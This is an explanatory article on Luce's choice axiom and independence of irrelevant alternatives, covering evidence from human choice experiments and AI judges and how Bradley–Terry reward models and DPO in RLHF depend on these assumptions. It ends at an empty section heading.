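# Luce's choice axiom and its independence assumption in Bradley–Terry reward models

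## The axiom and what it implies for choices between two options

Under Luce's choice axiom, the odds that people choose one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published the axiom in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*.

The axiom matters to AI because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a language model toward responses people prefer. Developers collect people's choices between two responses to the same prompt and use them to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for linking scores to choices, is the two-option case of Luce's theory.

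### What Luce assumed

People who face the same choice twice do not always choose the same way. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reports that people switch in about a quarter of repeated choices between gambles of roughly equal expected value. A theory of such behaviour has to use choice probabilities. P(x|S) denotes the probability that a person chooses x from the option set S, which contains all the options on offer in that choice.

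Probability theory alone does not tie the choice probabilities for one set of options to those for another. Ten options can form 1,013 sets of two or more, and a person's choice probabilities could in principle be unrelated from one set to the next. Luce wanted to connect them so that choices between pairs would help predict choices from larger sets.

Take an option set T, a smaller set S inside it, and a still smaller set R inside S. Write P(R|T) for the probability that a person choosing from T picks some member of R. Suppose also that every option in T has at least some chance against every other when the two are the only options. Then the axiom is:

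P(R|T) = P(R|S) × P(S|T)

Let T be a restaurant's full menu, S the fish dishes and R the trout alone. Under the axiom, the probability of ordering trout from the full menu equals the probability of ordering some fish dish from it, times the probability of ordering trout from a menu that lists only fish. This is an assumption about behaviour, even though it has the same form as the rule for conditional probability. Here P(R|S) is the probability of ordering trout when no meat dishes are available, and diners could order differently then than they do from the full menu.

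Luce's original axiom also had a clause saying that if a person never chooses x over some other option y in T, then deleting x from T does not change the probabilities of the other choices. Luce's example, which Horan's *Extended Luce Rules* repeats, is a gamble that is less likely than another to yield the same prize. Most later writers leave this clause out and assume that no probability is zero. *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) restores it and combines it with a transitivity condition from Luce's book. Together, the two conditions describe a person who first discards the clearly inferior options and then chooses among the rest in proportion to fixed values.

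### The ratio rule

Those fixed values follow from the axiom in a few lines. Assume from here on that each option has a positive probability in every pair. Zeros then cannot turn up in larger sets either, as Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, prove. Suppose P(a|T) were zero. For any other option b in T, the axiom with S = {a, b} gives

0 = P(a|{a, b}) × [P(a|T) + P(b|T)] = P(a|{a, b}) × P(b|T).

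The first factor is positive, so P(b|T) must be zero. The same goes for every other option in T, yet the probabilities in T have to add up to one.

Now let T be the set of all the options under study, and define the value of each option as its choice probability in that full set: v(x) = P(x|T). For any smaller option set S that contains x, the axiom gives

v(x) = P(x|S) × Σv(y),

where the sum runs over every y in S. The sum is positive, so one can divide by it:

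P(x|S) = v(x) / Σv(y)

The ratio rule assigns each option one positive number. An option's probability of being chosen from any set is its number divided by the sum of the numbers in that set. For ten options, nine ratios between these numbers determine the probabilities in all 1,013 sets of two or more options.

The values are unique up to a constant multiplier. Suppose other values w fit the same choice probabilities. In the pair {x, y}, the ratio of the choice probabilities equals both v(x)/v(y) and w(x)/w(y). So w(x)/v(x) is the same for every option, and w is v times a constant. For example, values of 5, 3 and 2 give the same choice probabilities as values of 50, 30 and 20.

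The ratio rule also makes precise the claim about odds. In any set S that contains both x and y, the sum cancels:

P(x|S) / P(y|S) = v(x) / v(y)

The right-hand side does not depend on S, so the ratio is the same across choice sets. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a name also used for a different condition on voting rules. When no probability is zero, IIA and the axiom are equivalent. To derive the axiom from IIA, we cross-multiply the equal ratios in S and the larger set T, which gives P(x|T) × P(y|S) = P(x|S) × P(y|T). Because the P(y|S) sum to one over all y in S, summing both sides over those y gives P(x|T) = P(x|S) × P(S|T), which is the axiom for a single option.

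Suppose a, b and c have values 5, 3 and 2. A person offered all three chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If c is removed, the probability of a rises to 5/8 = 0.625 and that of b to 3/8 = 0.375. The odds of a over b stay at 5 to 3 because c's 0.2 is divided between them in that proportion, with 0.125 going to a and 0.075 to b. The split would be the same even if c were nearly a copy of b, and the economist Gérard Debreu criticized the theory for this in 1960.

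### Scores, noise and rankings

Positive values are awkward to work with, and most modern users replace them with scores that can take any sign. Write v(x) = exp(r(x)). The ratio rule becomes

P(x|S) = exp(r(x)) / Σexp(r(y)).

Computer scientists and neuroscientists call this the softmax function, and economists call it the multinomial logit model. Multiplying every v by a constant adds a constant to every r, so only differences between scores have meaning.

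The same formula can also be derived from a random utility model, in which each option's value varies at random from one occasion to the next and the person picks whichever is highest at the moment. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had worked with normally distributed values since 1927. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that every Luce rule fits some random utility model. As Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) recount in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, later writers used the Gumbel distribution to construct one. A Gumbel variable falls below t with probability exp(−exp(−t)). If the momentary value of x is r(x) plus Gumbel noise that is independent across options, the choice probabilities are exactly Luce's.

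Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof. A Gumbel variable equals −log Y, where Y is a waiting time with the standard exponential distribution. Picking the option with the largest r(x) − log Y(x) is therefore the same as picking the one with the smallest Y(x)/v(x), which is the waiting time for an event that happens at rate v(x). These events are independent, and the chance that the event for x comes first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, v(x)/Σv(y).

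Yellott also found a weaker assumption that gives the same result. If someone choosing among coffee, tea and milk is instead offered k identical cups of each, it seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should not change. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only those with Gumbel noise satisfy this for every k, so the noise model and this requirement together imply Luce's axiom.

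The ratio rule extends to rankings if a person builds a ranking by choosing the best of all the options, then the best of what remains, and so on. This is the Plackett–Luce model. If a, b and c have values 5, 3 and 2, the ranking a, b, c has probability 5/10 × 3/5 = 0.3, and the reverse ranking has probability 2/10 × 3/8 = 0.075. The model needs an assumption beyond the choice axiom, since a person could rank from the bottom up instead. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen note in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking* that Luce supplied this assumption as a separate ranking postulate.

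### What is left when there are only two options

With two options the ratio rule has two terms in the denominator. Write P(a ≻ b) for the probability of choosing a from {a, b}. Then

P(a ≻ b) = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published this formula in 1952, seven years before Luce's book. It is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88.

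Luce's axiom relates choices from one option set to choices from another. In pairwise data, a and b appear together only in the set {a, b}, so no amount of such data can confirm or refute that the odds between them stay constant across option sets. With R = {a}, S = {a} and T = {a, b}, the axiom becomes P(a ≻ b) = 1 × P(a ≻ b), which is true of any behaviour. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) describes the axiom as "vacuous for binary choice".

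They can still refute the Bradley–Terry model, because it connects one pair with another. Since v(a)/v(c) is v(a)/v(b) times v(b)/v(c), the odds multiply:

odds of a over c = (odds of a over b) × (odds of b over c)

Under the product rule, the odds of choosing a over c equal the odds of choosing a over b times the odds of choosing b over c. Suppose a person chooses a over b with probability 0.6 and b over c with probability 0.7. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and their product is 3.5. The probability of choosing a over c must then be 3.5/4.5 = 7/9, or about 0.78. If a large sample put it at 0.65 or 0.9, no set of scores could fit all three pairs.

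The product rule is also all there is to test. Suppose it holds for every three options, with no probability equal to zero. Pick any option o as a reference, set v(o) = 1, and let v(x) be the odds of x over o. By the product rule, the odds of x over y are v(x)/v(y), and that is the Bradley–Terry model. Another way to write the rule is

P(a ≻ b) × P(b ≻ c) × P(c ≻ a) = P(b ≻ a) × P(c ≻ b) × P(a ≻ c).

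Each side of the product rule is the probability of a circular set of choices. A person whose choices are noisy will sometimes make circular choices, but under the rule both directions are equally likely.

Passing this test does not prove the axiom. The probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 7/9 correspond to values of 21, 14 and 6 for a, b and c. Under the ratio rule, a person offered all three options would choose a about 51% of the time, b 34% and c 15%. But someone else with the same pairwise probabilities could choose each of the three a third of the time, which would violate the axiom. Yellott proved a parallel result about noise. Several noise distributions, including Gumbel, yield the Bradley–Terry model for pairs, because a choice between two options depends only on the difference between two noise terms, and that difference can be logistic even when the noise is not Gumbel. Once the person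 also chooses from triples, only Gumbel noise agrees with Luce's axiom.

The product rule can test the Bradley–Terry model only when the compared pairs form a closed loop. If an experimenter compares a, b and c each with d and never with one another, there is no loop along which to multiply the odds, so any positive probabilities fit the model. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that adding the single option set {a, b, c} is enough to create a test. If the person chooses a over d more often than b over d, but picks b more often than a from {a, b, c}, the ratio rule is false. Their general version of the product rule covers any collection of option sets, but it constrains the choice probabilities only where the sets overlap in loops.

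### Transitivity and a weaker kind of independence

An exact prediction such as 7/9 (0.778) is hard to meet, and it depends partly on the choice of a logistic curve. Thurstone's model with independent normal noise of equal variance gives 0.782 for the same example, and an experimenter would need tens of thousands of choices to tell the two apart. Luce published a table in 1959 showing how closely the two models agree on pairs. So it is useful to know which consequences of the product rule do not depend on the curve.

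One of them is strong stochastic transitivity. If a person chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, then

P(a ≻ c) ≥ the larger of P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ c).

The product rule implies this because both sets of odds are at least 1, so their product is no smaller than either. In the example, strong stochastic transitivity requires only that P(a ≻ c) be at least 0.7. The moderate version requires at least 0.6, the smaller of the two probabilities, and the weak version requires at least 0.5. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) builds a model on the moderate version for choices in which the strong version fails.

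Amos Tversky and Edward Russo proved in 1969 that strong stochastic transitivity is equivalent to a form of independence that concerns only order. Rieskamp and colleagues state it for any four options:

if P(a ≻ c) ≥ P(b ≻ c), then P(a ≻ d) ≥ P(b ≻ d).

If a is chosen over one opponent at least as often as b is, then the same holds against every other opponent. In Luce's version, the "irrelevant alternative" is a third available option. Here it is the opponent, so data on pairs can test this condition.

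Independence leads to transitivity, which can be shown by treating a choice between an option and itself as a coin toss. If P(a ≻ b) is at least one half, then a does at least as well against b as b does against itself. By independence, a also does at least as well as b against c, so P(a ≻ c) ≥ P(b ≻ c). If P(b ≻ c) is also at least one half, the same reasoning with a as the opponent gives P(a ≻ c) ≥ P(a ≻ b). To handle ties, the converse also requires P(a ≻ c) to be strictly larger than both P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ c) when both are strictly above one half.

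Any model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity if it gives each option one fixed score and makes the probability of choosing an option rise with its own score and fall with its opponent's. Both Luce's model and Thurstone's equal-variance model do this. If people's choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, replacing the logistic curve with another will not fix the model, because each option would still have a single score.

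Luce would probably not have minded such a finding. Looking back in 1977, in a passage that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote, he thought the axiom's greatest strength was perhaps as "a canon of probabilistic rationality", which is a claim about consistent choice more than about what people do. In *Duncan Luce 1925-2012*, an obituary for the Society for Mathematical Psychology, Batchelder (2012) writes that Luce never offered the axiom as the correct theory of choice. He meant it as a simple theory with many surprising consequences, and he deliberately left out similarity between options and the effects of context. When people's choices contradicted one of those consequences, researchers could often see exactly which part of the axiom needed more work.

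## How people and AI judges depart from the axiom

Most known violations of the choice axiom come from similarity between options and the effects of context, both of which Luce left out of it. Ratios of choice probabilities are hard to estimate, and Luce thought a reliable test of his version of IIA would take several thousand observations, according to *Average choice* (Ahn, Echenique and Saito, 2015). Psychologists have mostly tested weaker conditions that concern only the order of the probabilities. Rieskamp and colleagues prefer these conditions because a reversal is a more striking failure than a small change in a ratio.

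### Near-duplicates

Debreu criticized the axiom in 1960 with a thought experiment. A music lover is somewhat more likely to choose a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony than one of a Debussy quartet. A shop then adds a second recording of the Beethoven, by the same orchestra under a different conductor. If the listener picks Beethoven over Debussy with probability 0.6 and does not care about the conductor, the three recordings have values of 3, 3 and 2, and under the ratio rule the probability of choosing Debussy falls from 0.4 to 0.25. It seems more plausible that it would stay near 0.4 and that the two Beethoven recordings would split the remaining 0.6. Debussy would then be the most likely choice of the three, even though the listener would usually choose either Beethoven recording over it if those were the only two options.

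Economists know the problem better as the red bus/blue bus problem. A traveller takes the car half the time and the blue bus half the time. If the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical, the ratio rule gives each option a probability of one third. The rule therefore predicts that the traveller will drive less often, even though the new bus differs only in colour.

Amos Tversky's 1972 theory of elimination by aspects avoids this result. In the theory, a person picks a desirable feature, or aspect, at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and discards every option that lacks it. This repeats until one option remains. Suppose the car's aspects have a total weight of 1, the aspects that the buses share also have a total weight of 1, and the two colours have tiny, equal weights. About half the time, the traveller first picks an aspect of the car and drives. Otherwise,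 the traveller rules out the car and chooses between the buses by colour. The probabilities are about one half for the car and one quarter for each bus.

This traveller splits evenly between car and blue bus, between car and red bus, and between the two buses. A Bradley–Terry model with three equal scores fits these choices perfectly, so the failure of IIA does not show up in pairwise data.

A trace does appear when one of the duplicates is slightly better than the other. *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, by Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, gives L. J. Savage's example of a pony, a bicycle, and a nearly identical bicycle with a speedometer. Suppose a child chooses the bicycle with the speedometer over the plain one with probability 0.9, and is evenly split between the plain bicycle and the pony. By the product rule, the child should then choose the better bicycle over the pony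 with probability 0.9, but a speedometer is unlikely to shift the choice between a bicycle and a pony that much.

Elimination by aspects explains why. When someone chooses between the two bicycles, the aspects they share have no effect, so the choice depends only on their small differences. When the choice is between a bicycle and the pony, everything that makes the bicycle attractive counts, and the speedometer adds little. Suppose the bicycles' shared aspects and the pony's aspects each weigh 1, and the bicycles' separate aspects weigh 0.09 for the one with the speedometer and 0.01 for the plain one. The bicycle with the speedometer is then chosen over the plain one with probability 0.90, the plain one over the pony with probability 0.50, and the one with the speedometer over the pony with probability 0.52.

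Tversky also ran experiments in which each person made the same choices many times. He predicted that each of two similar options would draw choices mainly from the other. According to Davis-Stober and colleagues, much of his evidence supports this prediction for one of the two options more than for both.

### Comparability

Savage's example has a counterpart in data. In 1992 Mellers and three colleagues studied three gambles with almost the same expected value:

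- A: a 29% chance of $3.00
- B: a 5% chance of $17.50
- C: a 9% chance of $9.70

People preferred gamble A to gamble B with a probability of 0.59, and B to gamble C with a probability of 0.72. The product rule predicts a probability of about 0.79 for preferring A to C, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 0.72, but the observed value was 0.51. These values are not direct counts of choices, because the researchers asked people how strongly they preferred one gamble to the other, and Rieskamp and colleagues converted the answers into choice proportions. The pattern appeared both with and without real payments.

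Mellers and Biagini attributed it in 1994 to how easily the options can be compared. B and C have similar chances of winning, so people look at the prizes, and $17.50 looks much better than $9.70. A differs from B and C in both its chance of winning and its prize, so people have to trade one against the other. A single score for each gamble cannot capture this, because the weight people give the prize depends on which gamble it is compared with.

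Older experiments counted how many triples of options violated strong stochastic transitivity. Coombs and Pruitt found violations in 25% of triples of monetary gambles, and Griswold and Luce in 26% of triples of gambles for cigarettes. Rumelhart and Greeno asked people which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour and found violations in 46% of triples.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many violations chance would produce. Suppose a person likes three options equally, so that every true probability is 0.5. Leaving ties aside, the observed proportions form a cycle a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the proportion for the first option over the last is the largest of the three, as strong stochastic transitivity requires, only a third of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce violations in three triples out of four, even though the true probabilities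 satisfy the condition. Mellers and Biagini provide better evidence, having reanalysed several data sets and found that violations follow a predictable pattern, occurring where similarity between two options should produce them.

In a 1985 experiment, Busemeyer found violations of the order version of independence, again using only pairs. Participants chose between a sure amount and one of two gambles, and he paid them according to the results. Both gambles averaged zero, but the low-risk one had a standard deviation of 5 cents and the high-risk one 50 cents. When the alternative was a sure loss of 1 cent, participants took the low-risk gamble 75% of the time and the high-risk gamble 56% of the time. When it was a sure gain of 1 cent, they took the low-risk gamble less often than the high-risk one, 30% of the time compared with 50%. Under the product rule, the choices against the sure loss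 imply that people would choose the low-risk gamble over the high-risk one with a probability of 0.70, while the choices against the sure gain imply a probability of 0.30. Busemeyer and Townsend later argued that a difference of a cent is easy to notice when a gamble varies by about 5 cents but hard to notice when it varies by 50.

### Decoys and compromises

Suppose someone is undecided between a 6-pound laptop with a 15-inch display and a 3-pound laptop with a 13-inch display. A shop then adds a third that weighs 3.5 pounds and has a 13-inch display. The third laptop is heavier than the 3-pound one and no better in any way, yet many experiments have found that adding such a decoy makes people choose the 3-pound laptop more often. This is the attraction effect, which Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982.

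The effect rules out all random utility models, not just Luce's. In these models, the options' values may vary together in any way, but their distribution does not depend on which options are offered. Whenever the light laptop has the highest value of the three, it also has the highest value of the original two, so adding the third option cannot make it more likely to be chosen. The effect also rules out elimination by aspects, whose choice probabilities, as Tversky showed, always fit some random utility model.

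In the compromise effect, an option becomes more attractive when it lies between two others. Simonson (1989) offered people cameras that ranged from cheap and basic to expensive and good. Given any two, they were roughly indifferent, but with all three on offer they chose the middle one most often. This violates Luce's IIA. Davis-Stober and colleagues show that the effect contradicts random utility only in its strong form, in which the middle option's own probability rises. In the weak form, its probability rises only relative to that of one rival.

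Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, questioned how often decoys work outside the laboratory. Most earlier experiments described products by numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2. The researchers ran 19 studies in which people could taste, see or otherwise judge at least one feature without a number, and found no attraction effect in any of them. In one study, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and adding a watered-down grape drink lowered the share choosing regular grape from 53% to 39%, though the drop could be chance (p = 0.06).

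They then changed only how they presented one feature of the options. The table gives the share of people who chose the option that the decoy should have helped, without the decoy and then with it.

| Options | Participants | Feature given as a number | Feature shown visually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first study | 507 | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| Gambles, second study | 791 | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
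| Televisions | 240 | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

The visual version showed a gamble's chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel, and a television's picture quality with a photograph. In a survey of about 4,000 people, the fall from 53% to 35% did not recur, but there was no attraction effect with photographs either. Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce the effect from five earlier papers that had used more realistic options. They did find a small effect, a rise from 34% to 41%, when people saw the photographs and rated them numerically before choosing.

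Later results are mixed. According to Davis-Stober and colleagues, a 2021 review by Spektor and others found that context effects depended on how the options were laid out, how concrete they were and how long people had to choose, and that some effects reversed. In 2020 McCausland and others had 141 participants choose from every set of two or more options from a fixed list, and found strong evidence against random utility for only 4 of them.

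The attraction effect may be weak when people compare AI responses, because they read text rather than a table of numerical ratings. When they see only two responses, there is also no third to act as a decoy. Comparability is a greater concern for pairwise data because it affects choices even between two options.

### Cycles

A person's choices can violate strong stochastic transitivity and still imply a clear ranking. A cycle is worse, because no ranking agrees with the person's usual choice in every pair. In 1969, Tversky looked for cycles using five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each of the next four added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Some participants usually chose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but preferred the last gamble to the first. Tversky argued that they ignored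 a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning, but not the difference of 4/24 between the first and last gambles.

Tversky had selected these participants because they had already shown inconsistent behaviour, so the experiment shows that cycles can happen, but not how common they are. Other researchers later replicated the result. Rieskamp and colleagues list several studies with systematic violations of weak stochastic transitivity, but conclude that such violations are rare and occur only in unusual circumstances. In Davidson and Marschak's 1959 study of bets, 7% to 14% of triples were intransitive. In 1968, MacCrimmon found that 8 of 38 business managers made some intransitive choices, but these choices did not look reliable.

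Counting cycles is a poor test of whether someone's preferences are transitive. Guo (2018), in *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?*, points out that five options form ten pairs, and that only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of choices between them agree with a ranking. Someone who chose at random would therefore look intransitive about 88% of the time. Guo also warns against pooling participants, since a group's majority choices can cycle even when no member's preferences do.

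Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) tested each person separately. They asked whether someone's choices could come from rankings that change from one occasion to the next. If so, the choice probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ c) − P(a ≻ c) ≤ 1

They found strong evidence against it for one of 18 participants. McCausland and Marley analysed part of the same data in 2014 and found moderate evidence against random utility for that person and mild evidence against it for one other participant.

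This result does not show that the other 17 satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. If a person uses the rankings abc, bca and cab a third of the time each, they choose a over b, b over c and c over a with probability 2/3 each. These preferences form a cycle, yet they satisfy the triangle inequality because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The dispute is also not fully settled. Guo compared transitive and intransitive theories on each participant's data from several experiments and found large differences between people. Rules of thumb that allow cycles, including Tversky's, fitted reasonably well.

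### AI judges

Developers often use language models in place of people to judge which of two responses is better. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three such judges on long answers to questions. GPT-4o's choices formed cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. On a different data set, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found cycles in 10.8% of cases for a smaller Llama-3 model and 7.6% for a larger one. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, or in half of those where a had already been picked over b and b over c. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer judges may be more consistent.

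Jahan and colleagues also assembled 1.3 million human preferences but report no cycle rate for them. Most of the source material comes from sites such as Reddit, where one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still received a higher score. Each comment has one score, so preferences built this way cannot cycle.

The Bradley–Terry model can be wrong even when cycle rates are low. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested strong stochastic transitivity in seven open-weight language models. In four tasks, the models compared pairs of items and chose the funnier joke, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers asked about every pair many times, using four wordings and presenting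 the items in both orders.

For each triple, the researchers measured how far the probability of choosing the first item over the last fell below the minimum that strong stochastic transitivity allows. To find out how much of this shortfall was due to chance, they fitted a curve in which an item's probability of winning rises with the difference between its average share of wins and its opponent's, then simulated new choices from the curve 1,000 times. The observed shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. Departures from the product rule were also larger than expected by chance.

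Many of these violations were small. With wording and order fixed, the average shortfall beyond chance ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.09, depending on the model and task. Some violations came from confusion about facts. In the city task, 13.8% of the triples that included Denver broke the condition for DeepSeek-R1 14B, against 5.7% across all cities. Chawla and colleagues propose that each model switches between several rankings. In most cases, a mixture of Bradley–Terry models predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. Their test covers only random utility models with independent, identically distributed noise, although they describe it as a rejection of all random utility models. Their mixture is itself a random utility model in the wider sense, which doesn't require such noise.

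Two studies came closer to testing Luce's own condition by changing the option set. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama-3 models rank three responses, then replaced one and checked whether the order of the other two reversed. When the replaced response was last in the list, the order reversed in 7.1% of cases for the larger model and 10.5% for the smaller. When it was first, the rates were 13.5% and 17.0%. Some of these reversals may be noise, because they do not report how often the order reversed when they repeated the same list.

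In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured that noise. They had Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option, sort texts into categories. They made nearly 300,000 calls, the kind of sample Luce thought necessary. Adding one option typically changed the odds between the correct category and its strongest rival by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, beyond the variation between identical calls. This happened even when the new option received almost no probability.

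They also added a paraphrase of the rival, which recreates Debreu's example. Under the ratio rule, the correct category's probability would fall from 0.66 to about 0.49, but it fell only to 0.64. Elimination by aspects predicts that the rival and its paraphrase would split the remaining probability evenly, but the paraphrase received only about a third of it. A second model, which scores each option separately and then converts the scores into probabilities, stayed close to Luce's rule, as its design requires, so the paraphrase took much more probability from the correct category than it did in the first model.

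None of these experiments varied the option set for people who rate AI responses. The experiments with people mostly used gambles and consumer products, and the experiments with AI responses used AI judges.

### Which conditions hold up

Rieskamp and colleagues found fewer violations of weaker conditions, and the results for language models follow the same pattern. There is good evidence that both people and models violate strong stochastic transitivity, and therefore the product rule. Weak stochastic transitivity has held up much better in people, and AI judges avoid cycles in most of the triples they compare. When weak stochastic transitivity holds, a single ranking matches the more frequent choice in every pair. A Bradley–Terry model may still predict the wrong frequency for that choice, especially if some pairs are much easier to compare than others. Rieskamp and colleagues expect models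 with one fixed score per option to work well when all the options are about equally similar to one another, but they consider that case unusual.

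## How a reward model uses the assumption, and when it misleads

Developers usually fit a reward model's scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, although the choices of people and AI judges follow it only roughly.

### From choices to scores

Each training example consists of a prompt x, the response a person chose and the response the person rejected. The loss for that example is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

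where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the person's actual choice. It equals 0.69 when the two scores are the same, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the average loss as small as possible.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that returns a single number at each position. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which the number at the end of the response is the score and training ignores the earlier numbers.

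In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought this loss into modern reinforcement learning. They trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people to compare video clips one or two seconds long. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards the model predicted for each moment in it. They presented the formula as a special case of a choice rule they credited to Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard.

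The researchers also adjusted the model to allow for mistakes, which people sometimes make even when one clip is far better. They assumed that 10% of answers were random, with either clip equally likely to be chosen, so the predicted probability of a choice never rises above 0.95. The adjustment breaks the product rule, but strong stochastic transitivity still holds because each clip still has a single score.

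Training data for language models rarely test the formula directly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each response typically appears in only one comparison. The comparisons therefore form no closed loops, and they could not contradict the product rule if every response could have its own score. The assumption still matters because a single network scores all the responses. Suppose people prefer detailed answers to brief ones in some comparisons, and brief answers to evasive ones in others. For similar prompts, the network then has to score detailed answers above evasive ones by roughly the sum of the two score gaps.

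### From scores to a tuned model

The next step is to tune the language model toward responses with high scores. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the tuned model writes response y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) the same probability for the original model. Tuning maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the original model, and β sets its strength. Without it, the language model could move toward unusual responses that the reward model scores highly only because it never saw anything like them in training. The best possible tuned model has a simple form:

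π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this result to skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the score:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' scores. Substituting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss that contains only the probabilities from the language model and the original model, which developers can minimize directly on the recorded choices.

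DPO therefore keeps the same assumption about how people choose. It still converts pairwise preferences into a single score for each response, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. Some later methods do not use the Bradley–Terry model. Kahneman-Tversky optimization, for example, learns from labels that mark single responses as good or bad.

Bradley–Terry reward models remained standard in 2026. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common objective for training reward models is based on the Bradley–Terry model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating the model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". Researchers increasingly use generative reward models, in which a language model acts as a judge, according to *IRPM* (2026). But *Human-AI Curation Synergy* reports that simple Bradley–Terry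 reward models with at most 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million preference pairs, outperformed generative ones and achieved the best results on seven major benchmarks.

### When people see more than two responses

Choices between two options cannot violate Luce's IIA, but a developer relies on it when fitting the ratio rule to choices among three or more responses. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They asked people to pick the best of four responses, to get more information from the time spent reading each prompt. Their loss was the negative logarithm of the probability that the ratio rule gives to the chosen response.

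Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) showed in *RLHF and IIA* how this can reverse a majority's preference. Suppose 60% of people like responses a and b equally and do not like c, while the other 40% like only c. When all three are on offer, the majority splits evenly between a and b, so the choice probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A reward model that fits these probabilities scores c higher than a and b by ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29.

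Under IIA, this gap implies that people would choose c over a 57% of the time if those were the only two options, but they would actually do so only 40% of the time. If the developer had shown people a and c as a pair, a's reward would have been higher than c's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The proportions are the same as in Debreu's record shop example, but here they describe a divided population instead of one undecided listener.

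Xu and colleagues also worked out how large a majority has to be to avoid this. They assume that there are two kinds of response, that each person likes one kind and is indifferent among responses of that kind, and that the reward model gives each kind one score. Let ζ be the probability that the language model supplying the responses writes one of the majority's kind, and let n be the number of responses that people see at once. For n of three or more, the majority's kind loses, given enough data, if the majority's share of the population is below

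F(ζ) = (ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ).

F(ζ) is the average share of responses that are of the majority's kind in sets that contain both kinds. Under the ratio rule, if the two kinds had equal scores, people would choose the majority's kind in that share of cases. When people choose it less often than that, training lowers its score.

With ζ = 0.8, the threshold is 0.60 for three responses, about 0.66 for four and about 0.78 for ten, so a 60% majority loses when people see four responses at a time. The threshold is exactly 1/2, and any majority wins, if people see only two responses or if ζ = 0.5. The problem grows as the language model gets better at writing what most people like, because the majority's favorites then compete with one another more often.

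In simulations with a 60% majority and ζ = 0.8, both standard RLHF and DPO learned to write the majority's kind of response when trained on pairs, but almost always wrote the minority's kind when trained on larger sets of responses. The result is this extreme partly because the drift penalty in these simulations weakens as the data set grows. With a fixed penalty, the damage depends on β. Suppose the original model writes the majority's kind 80% of the time and the reward model favors the minority's kind by ln(4/3). By the formula for the best tuned model, the majority's share falls only to 75% when β = 1, but to 18% when β = 0.1.

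### The Oppenheimer experiment

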